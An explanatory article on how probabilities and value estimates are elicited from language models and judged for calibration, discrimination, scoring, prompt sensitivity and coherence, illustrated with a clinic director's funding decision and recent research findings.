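# Probability and value estimates from language models: exact numbers, bands, comparisons and track records

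## What it means to ask a model for a probability or a value

Language models are programs that predict the next piece of text. People ask the assistants that run on them how likely something is and how much it matters, and the assistants often answer with a number. Statisticians, psychologists and forecasting researchers worked out long ago what conditions such a number must meet before anyone can calculate with it or check it, and most of their terms also apply to language models.

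Suppose a small clinic has money for one project next year, and its director asks an AI assistant to rank three candidates by their chance of success and by their worth. The assistant gives shorter waiting times a 70% chance and a worth of 6 out of 10, more vaccinations 40% and 9, and safer computer systems 85% and 5. These are two different kinds of estimate. The percentages are stated probabilities, which are likelihoods that the model writes in its answer. The clinic will eventually learn whether the project it funds succeeded. The worth figures are utilities, which are numbers for how good an outcome is for someone, and no later event will show whether vaccinations deserved a 9.

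Even a question that asks for a percentage has to name an event, a deadline and a way to decide whether the event happened. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used questions of this form, such as whether the official report for March 2026 would show US consumer prices up at least 4.0% over the year. The clinic might ask whether its average wait will be below 20 minutes in June, whether 80% of its patients over 65 will be vaccinated against flu by December, and whether it will pass an outside security audit before the year ends.

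The director then has four questions to settle before acting on the reply. Can she trust the numbers to track how things turn out? Are they precise enough that 70% is more informative than "likely"? Can a single scale measure the worth of both a vaccination campaign and a computer upgrade, when they serve different goals? And how could anyone check the estimates against outcomes?

### Three ways to get a probability from a model

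The simplest way to get a probability or value from a model is to ask for a number and read its answer. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) does this by default in Prophet Arena, its forecasting benchmark, where the prompt asks for the probability that a market on a real event will resolve to Yes. Any assistant can answer such a request in a single call. It is less clear what the number reflects. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, points out that a printed "70%" may partly reflect rounding or habits of following instructions.

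A researcher can also get a probability from a model without asking it to write one. Before each token (a word or piece of a word), the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the question allows only "Yes" or "No", the researcher can take the probabilities of those two tokens and rescale them to add up to 1. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) did this with ordinary models, and used written probabilities for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. For a longer answer, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it.

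The result is the probability of a particular wording, and the same meaning can be worded in several ways. In Dixon's example, a model reads a patient's record and assigns probability 0.45 to the phrase "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation", which means the same thing. Rewording the prompt without changing its information changes these probabilities to 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase is now different, but the total for "urgent" is still 0.60. That total is not the probability that the patient needs urgent care. To estimate that, Dixon fits a further rule on cases where the right probability is known. In the example, the rule turns 0.60 into 0.51.

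The token probability of an answer can depend heavily on the surrounding text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers that five open models had given to quiz and exam questions and measured each answer's token probability in different contexts. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, although the answers and their correctness had not changed.

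The third method is to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer recurs. It needs some randomness in the output, which a setting called temperature controls. It also measures something different from the other two methods. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) found this in a pilot test reported in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*. They asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, where a traveller leaving Indianapolis would fly. At low temperature, 300 separate requests for one destination all returned Chicago O'Hare. At the highest temperature they tried, 97% returned O'Hare and 3% returned Chicago Midway. But when they asked the model for a probability for each airport, one reply spread the chances over about 35 destinations.

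Huang and colleagues interpret the repeated answers as the model's single best guess and the written list as its spread of belief. Using the frequency of repeated answers as a forecast can therefore be misleading. A model that would write 40% for the vaccination target might well answer "no" to a yes-or-no question all hundred times, because "no" is the better guess each time. Counting those answers would put the chance of success at zero.

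The methods also differ in how much computation and access they require. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) counts one run of the model for a written number or a token probability, and one run per sample for sampling. Huang and colleagues note that most commercial services show token probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. The clinic's director, who uses a chat window, can ask for a written number and perhaps repeat the question to get more samples.

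### Forecasts and confidence in an answer

Suppose the director asks in what year the United States licensed its first measles vaccine, and the assistant replies "1963, 90% confident". The 90% is confidence in an answer, which is the model's stated probability that its own reply is correct. That reply is already right or wrong, and the director can check it in a reference book. The 40% for the vaccination target is a forecast of an event, and nobody can look up the outcome before December.

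A forecaster can be very confident in a middling probability. Anyone who has examined a fair coin, for example, is close to certain that the chance of heads is 50%. In one prompt from *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), the model must give the probability that a question will resolve as true and then, on a separate scale from 0 to 1, its confidence in that probability.

Confusing a model's confidence in its answer with the probability of the event causes errors. If a model is asked whether a clinic will pass its audit and answers "No, 90% confident", the implied chance of a pass is 10%, so recording 90% as the chance of a pass would be wrong. Token probabilities can be misread in a similar way. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) collected both a written likelihood for each forecast and the average token probability of the generated answer.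 The average token probability reflects certainty about the text produced, so it can be high even when the model writes "the chance is 40%".

Much of the evidence on models' probability estimates concerns their confidence in answers to quiz questions, because these questions are plentiful and have known answers. A good record on them is some reason for optimism about a model's forecasts, but the forecasts still need testing.

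### What arithmetic a number allows

An ordinal scale gives only an order. "Low, medium, high" is ordinal, and it stays ordinal if the labels are replaced with 1, 2, 3. One can sort such ratings and find the middle one, but differences and averages have no fixed meaning. Suppose two board members rate projects from 1 to 5. Project A gets a 2 and a 5, and project B gets two 3s, so A has the higher average, 3.5 to 3. If the five steps are renumbered 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8, which keeps their order, the same opinions give A an average of 5 and B an average of 6.

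On an interval scale, equal steps represent equal differences, so subtraction and averaging are meaningful. Ratios are not, because the zero point is a convention. For example, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 10. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so one value can be twice as much as another. Waiting times in minutes are on a ratio scale, and so are probabilities, since 0% means the event cannot happen and 40% is twice 20%.

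So the percentages in the assistant's reply support all the usual arithmetic, if they are good estimates. Arithmetic on the worth figures is harder to justify. Decision theorists treat utility as an interval scale, with an arbitrary zero and unit, and calculating an expected value (chance times worth, summed over the possible outcomes) requires at least an interval scale. Asking for "worth out of 10" does not guarantee one. Unless someone has checked that the step from 5 to 6 means as much as the step from 8 to 9, readers can safely treat 6, 9 and 5 only as a ranking, with vaccinations first and computer systems last.

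### Calibration and discrimination

A set of forecasts is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the things called 70% likely should happen. A single forecast cannot pass or fail this test, so the 70% estimate may still have been right even if the waiting-time project fails.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If 30 of 100 past clinic projects succeeded, a forecaster who says 30% for every project is perfectly calibrated, because 30% is the base rate, the overall frequency of success. But her forecasts don't help a director choose between three projects, since all three get the same number.

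She lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. Suppose a second forecaster says 60% for 40 of the projects, of which 24 succeed, and 10% for the other 60, of which 6 succeed. He is just as well calibrated, and he also separates likely successes from likely failures. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for the first forecaster, the same as guessing, and about 0.79 for the second. This measure depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it would still be 0.79 if he had said 95% and 80% instead, though those forecasts would be badly calibrated.

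Real models show the same split. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared written confidence with agreement over ten repeated samples, on 842 factual and mathematical questions of which the models got 28% right. After recalibration (an adjustment fitted to known outcomes), written confidence had the smaller calibration error, 0.037 against 0.070, largely because it stayed close to the base rate. Agreement had twice the resolution, 0.064 against 0.032. Resolution measures how far the success rates of differently rated groups spread out from the base rate. The models were all small ones from the Qwen2.5 family, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to current systems, but calibration error read by itself can mislead there too.

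### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score combines both qualities in one figure. It is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over all forecasts:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Over the 100 clinic projects, the forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.21, and the one who sorts them into 60% and 10% averages 0.15. Both are calibrated, so the difference of 0.06 is the second forecaster's resolution.

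A low score means little without such a comparison. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models questions from Polymarket, a betting exchange for real events, without search or background information. On about 1,500 questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onward, four Claude models from Anthropic, since superseded, scored between 0.183 and 0.192. A constant forecast at the base rate scored 0.216, so the models beat it by only 0.024 to 0.033. This comparison slightly understates the models' skill, because the constant was calculated from the outcomes of those same questions, which no forecaster knows in advance. Memory may slightly overstate their skill, since three of the four had training data running past June 2025, according to the dates listed in the paper, and may have remembered some answers.

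The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever actually happened. With natural logarithms and the sign reversed, so that lower is again better, a 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ on rare events. Suppose the clinic has a break-in, and one forecaster had given it a probability of 1% and another 0.1%. Their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998, while their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecast of exactly zero would have an infinite logarithmic score.

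Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best score she can expect by stating what she really believes. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows why. If she believes the probability is p and reports r, her expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

She can't change the last term. The first is zero when r equals p and grows as r moves away from p in either direction. With a belief of 70%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, a report of 90% has 0.25, and a report of 100% has 0.30. The logarithmic score also has its best expected value when r equals p. Many rules that look sensible don't have this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the honest 70% would have an average penalty of 0.42 and a report of 100% only 0.30, so she would score better by exaggerating.

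The argument assumes a forecaster who responds to the score. Scoring a model's forecasts after the fact gives it no incentive, but training it on the score can. Turtel and colleagues trained copies of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 resolved questions, rewarding each copy with a different proper score. On 965 new questions, the Brier score fell from 0.186 for the untrained model to 0.165 with either the Brier or the logarithmic reward. The logarithmic copy was better calibrated and the Brier copy discriminated slightly better, but the main comparison used only one training run per reward, so differences this small could be luck.

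## Whether a stated probability reports what the model knows

The clinic's director has a 70% on her screen and no track record to set beside it. Until some outcomes come in, her trust in the number has to rest on an argument about where it came from. The argument has four premises:

- Something inside the model tracks how likely the claim is to be true.
- The number that the model writes draws on that internal signal.
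- The number holds still when only the wording of the request changes.
- The number is calibrated, meaning that it matches outcomes.

Only tests against actual outcomes can settle the last premise. If they confirmed it for her kind of question, she could use the number without caring how the model produced it. The other premises matter when such tests are missing or cover different questions. If a model's numbers matched outcomes on quiz questions, but nothing inside the model separated likely claims from unlikely ones, she would have little reason to expect the match to continue on clinic projects.

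### The early studies, 2022 to 2024

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. When models proposed an answer and then judged whether it was true, the probability they assigned to the token "True" helped predict whether the answer was correct. When models were trained to predict whether they would know an answer, their predictions worked on familiar kinds of question but were less well calibrated on new ones.

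In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to write a numerical confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems, and it remained moderately well calibrated on other kinds of arithmetic. Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that chat models could often give well-calibrated confidence without special training. For models tuned on human feedback, written confidence was often better calibrated than token probabilities. However, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that models' written confidence tended to be well above their accuracy.

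Developers have long since replaced all of these models, so the scores are now only of historical interest, but the disagreement continued. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) summarizes the later literature as finding that written confidence is often miscalibrated, and notes that training on human feedback can make the miscalibration worse. Much of the newer work examines how the model produces the number, not only how accurate it is.

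### Signals inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at every token. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights that researchers fit on examples whose answers they know. If a probe can predict whether the model is right, the activations contain information about correctness.

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, fitted probes to models that judge which of two responses is better. They compared each probe's confidence with the confidence the judge wrote. The table gives calibration error for six of their eight judges. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping judgments by confidence, so lower is better.

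| Test set | Written confidence | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with a correct answer, from the same collection as the training examples | 0.074 to 0.213 | 0.018 to 0.075 |
| JudgeBench, a new and harder set | 0.107 to 0.263 | 0.048 to 0.135 |
| RewardBench, a new and easier set | 0.007 to 0.078 | 0.067 to 0.190 |

The probe did better than written confidence for all six judges on the first two sets and worse for all six on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the judges' high accuracy on RewardBench. The judges' overconfident numbers happened to be about right there, and the probes' more cautious estimates were too low.

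A low calibration error doesn't prove that a probe has found anything, because a forecast that always gives the base rate can have one too. Better evidence is that the verdicts in the probes' highest-confidence group were right more often than those in the judges' own highest-confidence group, although the probes' group was smaller. So the activations do contain information about correctness. It is harder to say how much of that information the written numbers miss. The researchers fitted the probes to known verdicts but left the written numbers unadjusted, so some of the probes' advantage is ordinary recalibration. They also had the judges express uncertainty in words before the verdict, so a probe could be picking up that hedging as well. A fairer comparison would fit a correction to the written numbers on the same examples.

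Token probabilities are another internal signal. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (Dixon, 2026) treats them as distorted readings and tries to correct them. Its test resembles the director's problem more than a quiz does, because the model has to weigh evidence about an uncertain state. Each of 520 invented scenarios gives starting probabilities for three states of a financial market (favourable, weakening and severe stress) and some evidence. Dixon generated the evidence from a known probability model, so he could calculate the exact probability of each state.

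In one scenario, the three states had starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Earnings were strong, credit and funding were easy, and activity was expanding. Only market volatility was unfavourable. The exact probability of the favourable state was 99.3%, but GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave it a token probability of 35% and gave the weakening state 65%.

Dixon converted the token probabilities to logarithms of their ratios, used 240 scenarios to fit a linear rule that predicts the exact answers from these logarithms, and tested the rule on 100 other scenarios. He measured error by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which shows how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they agree. For GPT-4.1-mini, the rule reduced the average divergence from the exact answer from 0.190 to 0.039. The model's most probable state was the right one in 81% of cases, up from 65%. A second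 small model, GPT-4o-mini, improved by a similar amount. A rule fitted on only 30 scenarios reduced GPT-4.1-mini's average divergence to about 0.045.

The raw token probabilities therefore contained much of the answer, but reading them at face value would have been a mistake. In a companion study on the same scenarios, Dixon compared how spread out the probabilities were with how uncertain the state really was. The correlation was about zero for the raw token probabilities and 0.74 after correction. However, fitting the correction rule requires cases with known probabilities, which the clinic lacks, and Dixon does not claim that the rule works beyond the models, prompts and type of evidence he tested. The rule also corrects token probabilities, and the model's written numbers may not draw on the same information.

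### From the signal to the written number

One test is whether a model's written confidence rises and falls with its token probabilities. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) tried this for machine translation in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*. They used translations from English into five languages by two open models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, in which human annotators had marked the errors. They asked the models in several ways how confident they were in each word or token. Written confidence and internal signals were about equally good at finding errors, and neither was very good. The two also hardly agreed with each other. The highest correlation for any language and method was 0.19, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

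The study shows that a model's written confidence does not simply restate its token probabilities. The number may still report an internal signal, because the weak correlation has other possible explanations. A translator can often choose between synonyms, so a low token probability may mean only that several words would have worked, as Marashian and colleagues point out. Two weak measures of the same thing will also correlate weakly, because each is mostly noise. And the researchers asked for confidence in a fresh prompt, without telling the model that the translation was its own, so the model was reviewing a text and had no earlier state to report.

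The written number can also lose information. Dixon had a model classify 200 short market commentaries, once through the token probabilities of set phrases and once by printing a probability for each category. The classifications matched the reference label 88.5% of the time with the phrase probabilities and 81.5% with the printed ones. The confidence interval on that difference is 1 to 13 percentage points. Because the labels came from a manual audit of the texts, this is evidence about reading comprehension more than about forecasting.

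### The objection that it is only more text

Some critics think the search for a link is misguided. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, point out that a model will reply when asked how confident it is, but that "the answer is more text". On their view, the model has learned how people express confidence but not how often those people are right. Their position paper, written at a company called Duo Dimensio, argues for building a different class of model trained directly on quantitative records.

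A stated probability is generated text, but that doesn't settle whether it reports what the model knows. When the assistant replies that the United States licensed its first measles vaccine in 1963, that is generated text too, and it is right because the training data left information about vaccines in the model. A written "90%" could depend in the same way on information about the model's own reliability. Experiments can investigate what the number depends on.

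If a stated probability follows only conventions about how people talk, it should depend on the visible text, such as its topic, its phrasing and the kind of answer. If it draws on an assessment the model has already made, changing that assessment inside the model should change the number even when every word stays the same.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, ran this experiment, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The prompt contained a quiz question and Gemma's own answer, followed by a request to rate its confidence. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break just after the answer cannot depend on the later request. The researchers copied those activations from a question on which Gemma had reported low confidence into one on which it had reported high confidence. The reported confidence fell,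 though the text of the question and answer had not changed. Copying in the other direction raised it. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between two questions with the same confidence, which controlled for the disruption that any swap causes. Swaps one token further along had no such effect.

Other interventions supported the same conclusion. When the researchers blanked out the answer's activations, confidence dropped to the lowest category. Putting back the activations at the line break alone restored only part of the confidence, so the model probably has other routes to the number. The activations also explained a good deal of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not, which fits the low correlations in the translation study. The researchers all work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma, but they report supporting evidence from two models made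 by other companies.

This is good evidence that a stated confidence can draw on an assessment formed before anyone asks for it, but much weaker evidence that the assessment is accurate. Gemma scored only 0.71 at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, where guessing would give 0.5. *Wired for Overconfidence* traces inflated confidence to a compact circuit, a small group of connected components inside the model, and reports that intervening on it improves calibration substantially. The stated number therefore seems to combine a real but modest signal of correctness with an upward bias.

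A defender of the objection could still reply that the signal only reflects how familiar the topic is to the model. Two further tests would help check this. One is to show the same question and answer to a different model of similar ability. If its confidence predicts the first model's errors equally well, the first model has no special knowledge of itself to report. The other is to compare the model's confidence in right and wrong answers to the same question, since familiarity with the topic can't explain a difference between them.

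### Reasoning and training on outcomes

Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma to give its rating without reasoning first. A reasoning model's stated confidence can depend on the text of its reasoning as well as on activations. Magistral Small, one of the other two models in the study, is a reasoning model, and the researchers include it in their evidence for a stored assessment. Reasoning doesn't seem to eliminate overconfidence. The judges in the probe experiments all reasoned before their verdicts, but on JudgeBench their written confidence was still off by 11 to 26 percentage points on average.

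Training on outcomes changes the argument more. Vandeventer and colleagues describe a model that has learned to talk about confidence from people's writing. That description no longer fits a model rewarded for probabilities that match events, like those Turtel and colleagues trained. Their trained models scored better, but they may have become better either at judging events or at writing down what they could already judge. Fitting the same kind of probe before and after training would help to distinguish these explanations. If the written probabilities improved but the probe did no better, the model had become better at reporting what it could already judge.

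### Rewording the request

If the director slightly rewords a request for an estimate and the answer changes from 70% to 45%, at least one of the numbers reflects something other than the project. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues tested for this in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), using 11 models, ten ways of estimating confidence and four sets of factual questions. They kept each question fixed and wrote ten versions of the instruction around it, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Then they measured how much the confidence varied across versions that produced equivalent answers.

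The models' written confidence hardly varied. Its standard deviation, averaged over the models, was about one percentage point on SciQ, a set of science questions, and two on PopQA, a set of general factual questions. The models whose size is public ranged from 7 billion to 123 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models did slightly better overall, but the trend was inconsistent across model families and methods.

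Written confidence also hardly changed when it should have, between answers that meant different things. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and measured sensitivity, which is how much further apart the confidence values are for answers with different meanings than for answers with the same meaning. It was 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA. In the measles example, the director might see 90% beside "1963" and nearly the same figure beside "1971". A number that never changes will pass any test of rewording, even if it is inaccurate. On PopQA, written confidence differed from the models' actual accuracy by 61 percentage points on average.

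Xia and colleagues showed in a simulation how easily standard scores miss this fault. They built an estimator that based its confidence on how hard each question was and ignored the answer, so its sensitivity was zero. It was still almost perfectly calibrated, and it gave a correct answer a higher confidence than an incorrect one 83% of the time.

The models did have some information that distinguished the answers. When the researchers asked them whether an answer was true and measured the probability of the token "True", as Kadavath and colleagues had done, sensitivity rose to 0.18 on SciQ and 0.25 on PopQA. This measure also separated right answers from wrong ones better than written confidence did. The weak point for these models is therefore turning the information they have into a stated number, which supports part of the objection. Their stated confidence seems to depend more on the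 question than on the answer.

Changing "answer" to "provide an answer" is also a mild test. Dixon tried larger changes on 24 of his market scenarios, using two models and corrected token probabilities. Paraphrases kept the estimate within a preset margin in 94% of cases for one model and all cases for the other. When the evidence was put before the definitions, with no change in content, these shares fell to 71% and 81%. *Foundations of Stochastic Lexical Calculus* (2026) compares two prompts that contained the same information. Their probabilities diverged by 0.009 on average, but by as much as 0.134. Fitting a separate correction to each prompt reduced the largest gap to 0.011. A correction fitted to one prompt may therefore fail on another, even with the same model. The shifts can be larger in conversation. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) found in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that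 how five commercial models expressed uncertainty depended heavily on the conversational context and the subject.

The director can run a small version of these tests herself. She can ask about the waiting-time project in several wordings, with the facts in a different order each time, and see how far the 70% moves. Then she can change a fact that matters, such as by telling the assistant that the project has lost half its staff, and check that the number falls. In a similar check, Dixon replaced one piece of evidence with a contradictory one, and his two models' corrected estimates moved in the right direction at least 95% of the time.

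## Whether a model's probabilities fit together

The director can also test the assistant by asking about logically connected events. Suppose it gives a 40% chance that at least 80% of her older patients will be vaccinated by December. In a new chat, she asks about the easier target of 70%, and it answers 35%. A clinic that reaches 80% has also reached 70%, so the second chance can't be lower than the first. She can tell that at least one of the figures is wrong months before the outcome is known.

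A set of stated probabilities is coherent if it follows the rules of probability. The chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. An event can't be less likely than another event that guarantees it. If two events can't both happen, their chances must add up to the chance that one of them happens. Similar checks work on quantities. For example, a genus can't contain more species than the family it belongs to, so a model's estimates of 60 species for the genus and 50 for the family contradict each other.

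### Bets that win whatever happens

A set of probabilities can satisfy several simple rules and still be inconsistent as a whole. In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published a test that detects any such inconsistency. It treats each stated probability as a price. A forecaster who says 40% should be willing to buy or sell, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. De Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no combination of such trades guarantees a profit. A combination that does is called a Dutch book.

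If all the prices come from one consistent distribution, every ticket costs what it is worth on average under that distribution. Any combination of trades then has an average profit of zero, so it can't make a profit in every outcome. The converse also holds, so the test catches every inconsistency. If no consistent distribution fits the prices, some combination of trades makes a profit in every outcome. The best such combination can be found by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under constraints.

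Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give an example from forecasts of a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. The model stated these probabilities:

- between −1 and 0: 0.4000
- between 0 and 1: 0.3833
- between −1 and 1: 0.8167

The first two ranges make up the third, but their probabilities add up to 0.7833, less than the third's 0.8167. A bettor can therefore buy tickets on the two narrow ranges and sell one on the wide range, each paying a third of a dollar, so that her stakes total $1. She pays (0.4000 + 0.3833)/3 = 0.2611 and receives 0.8167/3 = 0.2722, a gain of $0.0111. She keeps this gain wherever the return lands, because if it lands in either narrow range, one of her tickets pays the third of a dollar she owes on the ticket she sold, and if it lands outside both, no ticket pays.

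The guaranteed profit per unit staked also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. The probabilities for the two narrow ranges add up to 0.0334 less than the probability for the wide range, and the smallest correction splits that gap equally among the three. It raises the narrow ranges by 0.0111 each, to 0.4111 and 0.3944, and lowers the wide range by 0.0111, to 0.8056, so the figures add up apart from rounding. Any other correction changes at least one figure by more. Andrews and Sarkar show that, in general, the best guaranteed profit per unit staked equals the largest single change in the smallest correction. The profit is therefore also a minimum for the largest error. Here, at least one of the three figures is off by 1.1 percentage points or more, whatever the right probabilities are, though the test can't identify which.

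### Fifteen models and 14 questions

Andrews and Sarkar applied this test to 100 stock-days (a particular stock on a particular date) from August to December 2025. For each, they gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, with edges at −1, 0 and 1, and asked for the probability of each range and of every combination of ranges, 14 events in all. They put each question in a separate session, as if different users had asked.

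The researchers collected 365,100 answers from 15 models. About 345,500 came from GPT-OSS-120B, which they chose for their detailed experiments partly because it had looked unusually coherent in early trials. The guaranteed profit from betting against its probabilities averaged 0.0021 per unit staked and reached 0.01 on only 6 of the 100 stock-days, so the worked example is an extreme case. Rounding to four decimals could account for at most 0.00005 of the profit per unit staked.

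The other models were less coherent, with averages as high as 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making that model's answers coherent would require moving at least one figure by about 20 percentage points on a typical stock-day. The models' Brier scores varied much less, from 0.1966 to 0.2157. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91, so the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

The models' Brier scores are close together partly because daily stock returns are so hard to predict. A forecaster who knows nothing about stocks could give each range of returns 25% and add these up for the combinations. Her answers would be perfectly coherent, and her Brier score would be 0.214 whatever the returns were. The least accurate of the 15 models did slightly worse than that, and the best did only 0.018 better. Accuracy might vary more between models on questions where knowledge helps more.

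GPT-OSS-120B was also less coherent on questions with more logical connections. Adding joint questions about two stocks, such as whether both would end up in a given range, raised the average profit by 0.0024. Extra questions can never lower this measure, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. Sets whose joint events added up to one of the single events were still less coherent than the other sets, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

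### How the prompt changes coherence

In further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, Andrews and Sarkar kept the 14 events fixed and changed the prompt. Listing in the prompt how often past returns had fallen in each range made the answers more coherent. Instructing the model to count those frequencies itself, start from them and then apply its judgment made the answers much less coherent. This may be because the model recounted them in every session and made different errors or adjustments each time.

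Naming the company reduced coherence a little, and adding a news headline about it reduced coherence a lot. A headline is a good reason for the probabilities to change and might well improve a forecast, but the new probabilities should still have fitted together because all 14 questions came with the same headline.

Most of the irrelevant notes that the researchers tried also increased the profit, in some cases about tenfold. One note mentioned that the user had drunk coffee that morning, and another that her phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases came from "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a remark that her gut feeling was a probability of around 70%. If this last remark pulls every answer towards 70%, the probabilities of an event and its opposite will add up to more than 100%.

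Averaging five answers to each question improved coherence only slightly, because 95% of the questions got the same answer all five times. Asking about several events in one prompt had a larger effect. Pairing each event with its opposite improved coherence, while pairing more loosely related events reduced it. Listing all 14 events in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* found a similar pattern with real forecasting questions about politics, technology and other subjects. When the researchers asked related questions in separate chats, the answers broke the tested rule more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked them in the same chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 in one out of 30.

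These results show that models can apply the rules of probability when related questions are in the same prompt, but not that their estimates become more accurate. A model that has already answered 40% can calculate a consistent next answer even if the 40% was a poor estimate. Separate chats are therefore better for finding contradictions, while a single prompt is better for producing numbers to use together in a calculation.

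*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) offers one explanation for contradictions between chats. Suppose half the training text comes from authors who assert a claim and half from authors who deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of perhaps 80% in one style and 20% in the other, because style is good evidence of which group is writing. A user who asks the same question in both styles will get contradictory answers, and more data of the same kind won't remove the gap. The argument applies to models trained only to predict text, and later chat training may reduce the effect.

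### Coherence as evidence of accuracy

A coherence test doesn't require outcomes, so it can be applied to forecasts years before they resolve. Andrews and Sarkar also asked for probabilities of single-day returns two, five and ten years ahead. The average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the average for next-day returns.

The test also finds faults that calibration misses. Exactly seven of the 14 stock events happen on any day, so someone who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated. But her probabilities for the four separate ranges add up to 200%, and a bettor can win 0.25 from her for every unit staked. Matta, Naphade and Zou report in *Rethinking LLM Confidence* that widely used ways of estimating a model's confidence break coherence conditions even though they seem well calibrated.

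Passing the test proves much less. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is coherent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) notes that coherence guarantees that some set of beliefs could explain the answers, but those beliefs may be terrible.

In practice, more coherent models have often been more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models from that year on ten logical rules. One rule was that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Even o1-mini, then one of the better reasoning models, failed more than half the checks of this rule. A model failed a check if its answers were at least about as contradictory as giving the event 50% and its opposite 60%.

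Some consistency checks predicted accuracy better than others. One tested whether the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B given A, equalled the chance of both. Violations of this rule correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the check that the chances of A and not-A add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. The multiplication check may have been more informative because a model that answers 50% to everything fails it, since half of 50% is 25%, but passes the check on opposites. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. A high correlation across models is therefore weak evidence that a particular coherent answer is right.

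The size of a contradiction depends on how it is measured. Suppose a model gives an event and its opposite probabilities of 50% and 60%, or of 89% and 1%. Measured by the profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked, the two contradictions are the same size, because both pairs miss 100% by ten points. Paleka and colleagues used a logarithmic measure, which gives 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. Their measure is better for rare events, where the difference between 1% and 11% can change a decision.

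### Repairing an incoherent set

Any incoherent set of probabilities can be improved without knowing the outcome. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that under any proper scoring rule, every incoherent set has a coherent alternative with a better total score whatever the outcome. For the Brier score, the coherent set nearest to the original is always such an alternative, with distance measured as the square root of the summed squared changes.

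One of their examples can be applied to the clinic's security audit. Suppose the assistant gives a 95% chance of passing without any criticism but only a 55% chance of passing at all. The nearest coherent pair is 75% and 75%. The table gives the sum of the two squared errors, so lower is better.

| Outcome | 95% and 55% | 75% and 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Passes without criticism | 0.205 | 0.125 |
| Passes with criticism | 1.105 | 0.625 |
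| Fails | 1.205 | 1.125 |

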